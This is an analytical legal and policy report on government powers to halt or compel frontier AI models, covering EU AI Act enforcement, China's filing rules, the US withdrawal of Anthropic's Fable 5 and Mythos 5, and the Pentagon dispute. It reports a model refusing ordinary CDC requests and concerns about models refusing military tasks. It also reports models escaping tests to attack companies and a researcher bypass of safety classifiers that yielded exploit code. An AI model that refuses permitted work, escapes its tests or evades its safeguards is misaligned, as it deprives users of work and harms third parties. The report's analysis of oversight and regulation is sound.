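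Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and a company that expects an investigation may behave more carefully before anyone orders it to. The signatories of the open letter still want the Commission to use the full sequence of measures, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. Going further would also be politically risky. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and formal proceedings against two of them would probably renew the dispute.

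cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that a company should not put a system on the market if the company itself says the system is very dangerous. The law does not let the Commission block a release on that basis alone. An interim order requires a prima facie breach of the Act, and a developer that openly describes a dangerous capability, assesses it carefully and installs strong safeguards may not have breached it.

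### Models that stay inside the company or outside Europe

In discussing the hacking incidents, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that the AI Act may not cover a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A recital (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation), quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), excludes models used before their release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". Constantin mentions lawyers who argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover testing.

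One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains, and an agent that attacks a real company is no longer confined to a laboratory. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials with human participants and official approval, which describes an escape poorly. A better reply may be that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. If the model was on the European market, or later went on sale there, the Commission could treat the escape as evidence that the developer had assessed those risks badly. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, under which the incidents amount to a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

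The Act is harder to apply to a model that never leaves the company. Under the same recital, a model is not on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An experimental model that only runs laboratory tests would probably qualify for this exception. A model that writes most of the code for a product sold in Europe might not, depending on how a court reads "essential". The Code's promise about using a model with unacceptable risks could cover internal use, but a signatory could argue that the promise only covers models within the scope of the Act.

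The Act also does not require developers to offer their models in Europe, and it generally does not apply to those that don't. Under the definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, a developer makes a model available when it supplies the model on the EU market as part of its business, even if it charges nothing. A free download offered to Europeans can therefore count, but a service offered only to Americans does not, even if hackers later use it against a European hospital. If the Commission ordered a withdrawal, the developer could comply by cutting off European customers while still serving everyone else.

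*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises two opposing views on whether European rules will influence models sold elsewhere. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra paperwork only to its European customers. The other is that signatories will adopt the European standard worldwide, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate version for each market costs too much. The second view is more convincing for measures such as safety training than for decisions about where to release, because a hosted service can block a region with very little engineering work, however many sales it loses.

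### China's assessment and filing

China regulates the public launch more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a company whose service has "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This category is broad enough to cover most public chatbots.

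In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published criteria for the assessment. A company had to compile at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Most of the listed risks concerned content, such as challenges to the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy, so a model could pass even if it was very good at finding flaws in software.

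A filing is not formally a licence, and the older algorithm rules to which Article 17 refers let a company file within ten working days after its service starts. In practice the procedure has worked much more like approval before release, because the regulator can delay a launch by declining to accept a filing. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, limited it to invited users, and opened it to the general public at the end of August, once the authorities had cleared it.

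This control covers the service, not the model itself. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so internal deployment falls outside the procedure. After launch, the authorities can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious. They can also have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules. These powers work against a website or an app, but not against copies of DeepSeek or Qwen weights that people abroad already have.

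### How unusual these powers are

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, searched forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam for legal powers to halt AI systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully settles how to coordinate a stop, what evidence must be preserved and when the system may run again. The count depends on which instruments Perez chose and what he counted as a requirement, so it does not show what share of the world's AI laws contain such a power.

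Some of the provisions he discusses are also quite different from an order to a developer. The AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system (one used in a sensitive field such as hiring or medical care) with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This is a design rule that does not specify who must press the button or when. It will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, which applies to a service that is already running.

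Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents in laws, guidance, strategies and proposals as of 30 July 2026, and noted where they confirmed that a jurisdiction had none in an area. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction placed a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it. Governments have set up bodies to test models, but almost none of those bodies has the power to act on its findings.

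The study is a working draft, and its count of provisions gives a strong statute the same weight as a paragraph in a strategy document. Still, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) supports a similar conclusion using a different method. It rated the public arrangements of 24 countries on 22 indicators, and fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on the indicator that includes control over deployment. That indicator measures general preparedness, so a country could score well on it without having any power to order a withdrawal.

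Governments can also restrict AI services under older laws, which a survey of AI rules can miss. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, under privacy law that predates ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service there and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek in January 2025, after the company said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so the order could restrict only the company's own service.

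## What happened when the United States ordered two models withdrawn in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two models the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic objected but switched both models off for every customer that night. The department dropped the requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

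Anthropic wanted to keep offering Fable 5, said so publicly, and stopped because the government ordered it to. But the department relied on export control law, which it had never before used to control access to an AI model. A lawsuit against the order ended before a court decided whether that law covers people who use a model over the internet.

### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic released only Fable 5, the more restricted version, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked with the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company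 had also told the government about the release date several times and that the government did not object.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

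Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the company must obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Export rules define a foreign person as a foreign company or anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so the requirement applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

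Anthropic cut off Americans too because the letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States. A hosted service can block a whole country fairly easily, but a location filter can't distinguish a Canadian engineer in San Francisco from an American colleague, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If Lutnick had restricted only exports to people abroad, Anthropic could probably have kept serving customers with American addresses, although some users abroad would have got through by disguising their location.

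The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse or a port, and that a cloud service has none. But Anthropic's control of the service was an effective chokepoint, although R Street is right that the company could not track who ultimately read the model's answers, since any American could have forwarded them to a foreigner. Anthropic had no way to separate out its foreign customers, so the restriction on foreigners led to a shutdown for everybody.

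Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect, but companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software first had to find every place where that software called it.

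Access returned in two stages:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Withdrawn from all customers | Withdrawn from all customers |
| 26 June | Still withdrawn | Cleared for approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Licence requirement lifted | Licence requirement lifted |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Available to approved US organisations, with talks on wider access continuing |

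### Where the accounts conflict

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how much notice the company had. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and senior White House officials told Politico that the export controls were a last resort. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that nobody had mentioned such a threat before. On either account, less than a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter.

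They also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reports Sacks's claim that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". In Politico's account, Amodei told officials that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic complained that officials had not explained their concern properly, without which it could not fix the fault. But by Friday evening the company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and received what it called "verbal evidence", so it knew roughly what the concern was. It seems fairly clear that the government asked for a withdrawal before ordering one, and that Anthropic kept the model running until the letter arrived.

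The most important disagreement is over how serious the bypass was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known. That statement did not mention that, in one case, the model had also produced code demonstrating how a flaw could be exploited. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, disclosed this. It also reported that every model the company tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, could produce the same demonstration, and that several weaker models could find the same flaws.

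Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders of computer systems normally ask. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

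Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report added little to what an attacker could get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what an attacker might have obtained by developing the technique further. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A gap in such a model's filters could be more dangerous than the same gap in a weaker model's. An administration official similarly told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they had not passed the level that Mythos set. However, thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

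The government has published less to support its side. Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says researchers from the same centre tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has reported the researchers' view fairly, that view is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

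Semafor reported that government officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Some commentators suspected that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied that it was.

### How the models came back

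Officials could demand better safeguards and test them, but they relied on Anthropic's engineers to build them. Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says the new classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

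The repair made Fable 5 somewhat less useful, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests, reasoning that someone who got slightly past the filter would still be far from anything dangerous. It considers Amazon's technique a breach of this safety margin. A government that orders a developer to close every such gap will usually make the model less useful to legitimate users, including people who defend computer networks.

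The order could also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that controlling the models might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix them, because many such researchers are not American. Lutnick removed this obstacle for Mythos 5 in a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter let Anthropic provide the model without a licence to its own foreign employees, and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" and left the restriction on Fable 5 in place.

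In a third letter, on 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return as US lifts Anthropic's export control* quotes Politico's report that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government tests. Most of these commitments concern future models, so the government obtained much more than a fix to Fable 5.

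The standard Fable 5 had to meet before it could return is much less clear. In a letter on 18 June, four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether the department had tested other companies' models in the same way (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Without published criteria, a developer in Anthropic's position has to guess how much it must fix to satisfy the department, and outsiders can't tell whether the department lifted the order because the danger had passed or because the company had made enough concessions.

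Anthropic acknowledged that developers and governments have no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale based on four questions: how much the technique adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort turning it into an attack takes, and how easily others could learn it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. A government might reasonably want someone other than the developers to do the scoring.

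### The power that the department used

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses, known as "dual-use" items. BIS administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick cited one provision of the act and one of the regulations.

The first was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second was section 744.22(b) of the regulations. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export because there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia.

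BIS gives this notice in an is-informed letter, which is confidential and immediately imposes a licence requirement on one named company. The bureau does not have to publish a draft rule and invite comments first. Kessler told the House committee that such letters also need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes their usual purpose as restricting sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letters suit cases where a shipment may leave next week, as well as hosted models, which a developer can withdraw the same evening.

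The provisions fit the order less well than the procedure did. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026), in an analysis republished by Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department's finding of risk some factual basis, but says a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds has no precedent. The department could answer that a foreign intelligence service can pose as a customer anywhere, so a control limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. That is a fair point, but it would justify a worldwide control on almost any online service that an intelligence agency might find useful.

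The House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that another part of section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He may be right about is-informed letters under the regulations, but that does not mean the department could rely on section 4817 without following the process that section requires.

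R Street also objects that the withdrawal order amounted to the compulsory clearance that President Trump had disclaimed ten days earlier in Executive Order 14409. This is persuasive as a description of the administration's policy but weaker as a legal argument, because the executive order provides only that it does not itself authorise licensing. It did not remove powers the department already had under the 2018 act.

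### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Export controls cover technology as well as physical goods, so emailing controlled technology abroad is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule in section 734.13(b), a company can also export technology or source code without sending it abroad, because revealing it to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to the country the foreigner comes from. For example, an American company that shows controlled blueprints to a French engineer in Texas has exported them to France.

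Suppose a French engineer in Texas asks Fable 5 a question and receives an answer. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on whether the controlled item is the model's weights, the answer, or the use of the model.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export controls. Sending them to Paris would very probably count as an export if they were a controlled technology. But the French engineer never receives them, because they stay on the servers. A control on the weights alone would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, and would not affect ordinary customers.

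Even the status of the weights is less settled than it once looked. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put certain weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Lutnick's letter named the two models without singling out weights, and Mayer Brown believes the department had never before treated the models themselves as controlled technology. The act defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item.

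The answer does reach the engineer. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use something the regulations already cover, such as equipment for cyberattacks. On this theory, it matters what the engineer asked, because detailed instructions for building a restricted hacking tool might be controlled while a cooking recipe would not be.

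The theory supports a control on dangerous answers, but the department also blocked harmless ones, such as the soup recipe. To justify a ban on all foreign use, it would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the two, which revives the factual dispute over the bypass. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two legal difficulties. Lutnick's letter was directed at the models and did not mention particular outputs. Most of the answers also did not exist yet, so the department would be controlling the possibility of access to them, and BIS has said that the possibility of access is not a release.

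That leaves access, the ability to send the model requests and read its responses. Nearly all of the order's practical effect depended on treating access as an export, and the department's own past positions count against doing so. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when it issued the order. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a "release" must reveal the underlying technology, and that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily enough.

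The department's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, which means training a rival model on the original model's answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting abilities from its models this way. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model, giving someone unlimited use of it starts to resemble handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. By analogy, the possibility of laboriously reconstructing a model from its answers should not make every answer a release. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation can succeed without recovering the original weights.

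Congress has also considered the gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items the regulations cover. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS needed new authority to do this. The bill is some evidence for that reading, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have, and a bill that only one chamber has passed does not change the law.

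Anthropic could also have used section 734.7 as a defence, which exempts software that is already widely available. According to Harvard Law Review, this defence is plausible because the public was already using Fable 5. But the company would have had to argue that offering a service to the public makes its software public, while also arguing that using the service reveals nothing about that software. A court might have found it hard to accept both arguments.

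Three days after the order, before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least facially plausible". Harvard Law Review, which had read the letter, concluded that the department's authority was novel and uncertain. Harvard Law Review's judgement seems safer. The department had a reasonable claim to authority over foreign employees who handled the weights, but a much weaker claim over the customers whose access it ended.

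### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic never tested these arguments in court. It announced that it disagreed with the order but would comply, and within days its staff were negotiating with officials. It had strong reasons to settle quickly. The letter threatened criminal penalties, the company had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier, and a court victory in the autumn would have mattered little to customers who had switched to a competitor in June.

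One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, filed *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June. It depended on Fable 5 to build its product, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint because rivals would move ahead while it waited. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement in the meantime.

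Legion argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from certain emergency economic sanctions. That argument had a weakness, because the exemption is in the sanctions statute and Lutnick had relied on a different one.

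The case ended before a judge could settle any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the department lifted the order. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said afterwards that companies building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (quoted in Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The government had not lost in court and could send another developer the same kind of letter. If it again withdrew the order within three weeks, the next lawsuit might end the same way.

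### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it was releasing its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners at first. It had shown the government what the models could do, and the government had asked it to limit the release. OpenAI said it had told officials which partners were taking part. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also reports that the government asked OpenAI to release the models to vetted partners only.

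No order required the delay, so OpenAI could legally have declined the request and released GPT-5.6 to everyone, at least until it received a letter ordering otherwise. OpenAI called the delay a "short-term step" and said it expected wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. It had complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

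It is hard to establish whether the threat of a letter explains OpenAI's decision. The company may have shared the government's concern about hacking, or wanted to help shape the new process while it still could. But it decided two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models. An administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, and a person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

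In July, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. A developer might well win a court challenge to the use of those tools on a hosted model, but it would have to keep the model offline or risk criminal penalties until the court ruled.

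## Can a government make a developer supply a model or remove its restrictions?

Three months before the American government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models, it quarrelled with the company because it wanted fewer restrictions on the use of Claude models. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human approval of each strike. In March 2026 the department excluded Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. A federal appeals court upheld that exclusion in September, but Anthropic has kept both restrictions.

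A government can nearly always stop buying from a developer. Its power to make other companies stop buying from it is more contested, and its power to make the developer supply a model is narrower still. No court has decided whether American law lets officials order a developer to retrain a model.

### The contract and the two refusals

Judge Rita Lin gives a detailed history of the dispute in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department's version, Claude Gov, had a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited the two disputed uses.

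That autumn, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two. Amodei defended the one on autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. He defended the one on surveillance by arguing that AI made possible a kind of monitoring that existing law did not anticipate. A better model might resolve his concern about reliability but would probably strengthen his objection to surveillance.

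An Anthropic executive added to the distrust by asking a software supplier about Claude's part in a military operation. According to the conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic filed in court identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, cited the question as evidence that Anthropic was unreliable. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop Claude's use in the operation, and neither side disputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to it. Michael also complained that Anthropic expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to a restriction.

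On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

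Hegseth signed formal determinations against Anthropic under two statutes on 3 March. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. On 4 March Michael was still exchanging draft contract terms with Amodei and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

### Two statutes, two rulings

Both statutes let officials exclude a supplier from certain government purchases. Congress wrote them to address hidden threats, such as a manufacturer secretly altering its equipment so that a foreign government can use it to spy. Anthropic had to bring two cases because challenges under the second statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

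| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Ruling | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |
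| First Amendment | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech | The department acted because of a contract dispute |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the first definition. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the department had accepted them for months. The department had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The company showed that it could not see the department's prompts, and that it could not change or shut down a model once the department was running it. The government then abandoned the claim.

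This reverses the usual position under hosted access. The department had technical control of the copies it was running, and the usage policy was only a contractual promise. Anthropic could not have detected or prevented a forbidden use, except as far as it had trained the model to refuse.

Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on that training in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas noted that Anthropic embeds restrictions in Claude, which had stopped the model from doing things government users asked for. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates how the model functions. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that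 its motives did not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute, because "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility in a way that "any person" and "manipulate" do not.

According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. The evidence for this worry was thin. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates.

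That makes the concern more plausible for the next version of Claude than for the one the department already had. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software. It must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. Those tests would probably catch a model that refused routine military work. They might miss a refusal that occurs only in a rare combat situation, and the department reasonably would not want to discover it there.

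Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to deceptive or subversive conduct, as the National Law Review explains. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list of specific acts as covering only acts of the same kind, and she applied that principle here. She warned that under the majority's reading a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

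The majority's best argument is that Congress wrote "adversary" into the older law but chose "any person" in 2018. But if the definition covers any developer whose training limits what its model will do, it covers every frontier developer. The National Law Review suggests it could also cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described different threats.

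The statute also requires officials to find that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. However, the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slower review of each system that used Claude. If courts are usually that deferential, these requirements will protect few suppliers.

### Punishment for speech, or a dispute over terms?

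The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its opinions, but it does not require them to accept the company's contract terms. Amodei had both refused a clause and argued publicly for limits on military AI.

Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation said that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had publicly accused it of "arrogance". Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they kept negotiating after the designation and later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, since the department had tolerated that advocacy for years and kept trying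 to reach a deal after Amodei published his views.

The courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin's case included Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on any dealings between military contractors and Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence. She called the ban a "secondary boycott" that no statute authorised. The D.C. Circuit considered a narrower exclusion that applied to the department's own systems and contracts. This difference doesn't fully explain the conflicting findings on motive, because Hegseth signed both formal determinations on the same day, at the end of the same dispute.

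Both rulings may still be overturned. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same three judges or the full court. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, though the other judges could adopt the argument in Henderson's dissent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds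 Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises that contractors must treat the exclusion as binding in the meantime, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

### Refusing to buy is not compelling supply

Neither court questioned the department's right to choose another supplier. Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free" to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch from Claude. If Hegseth had simply let the contract end, Anthropic would have had very little to sue over.

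The exclusion went further because it also restricted other companies' choices. For example, an aircraft manufacturer that uses Claude to write maintenance software for the air force would have to remove Claude from that work, even if it had no objection to Anthropic's terms and never intended to use Claude for surveillance or weapons. If its military and civilian teams share the same software, it may drop Claude everywhere, and Anthropic would then lose civilian business too.

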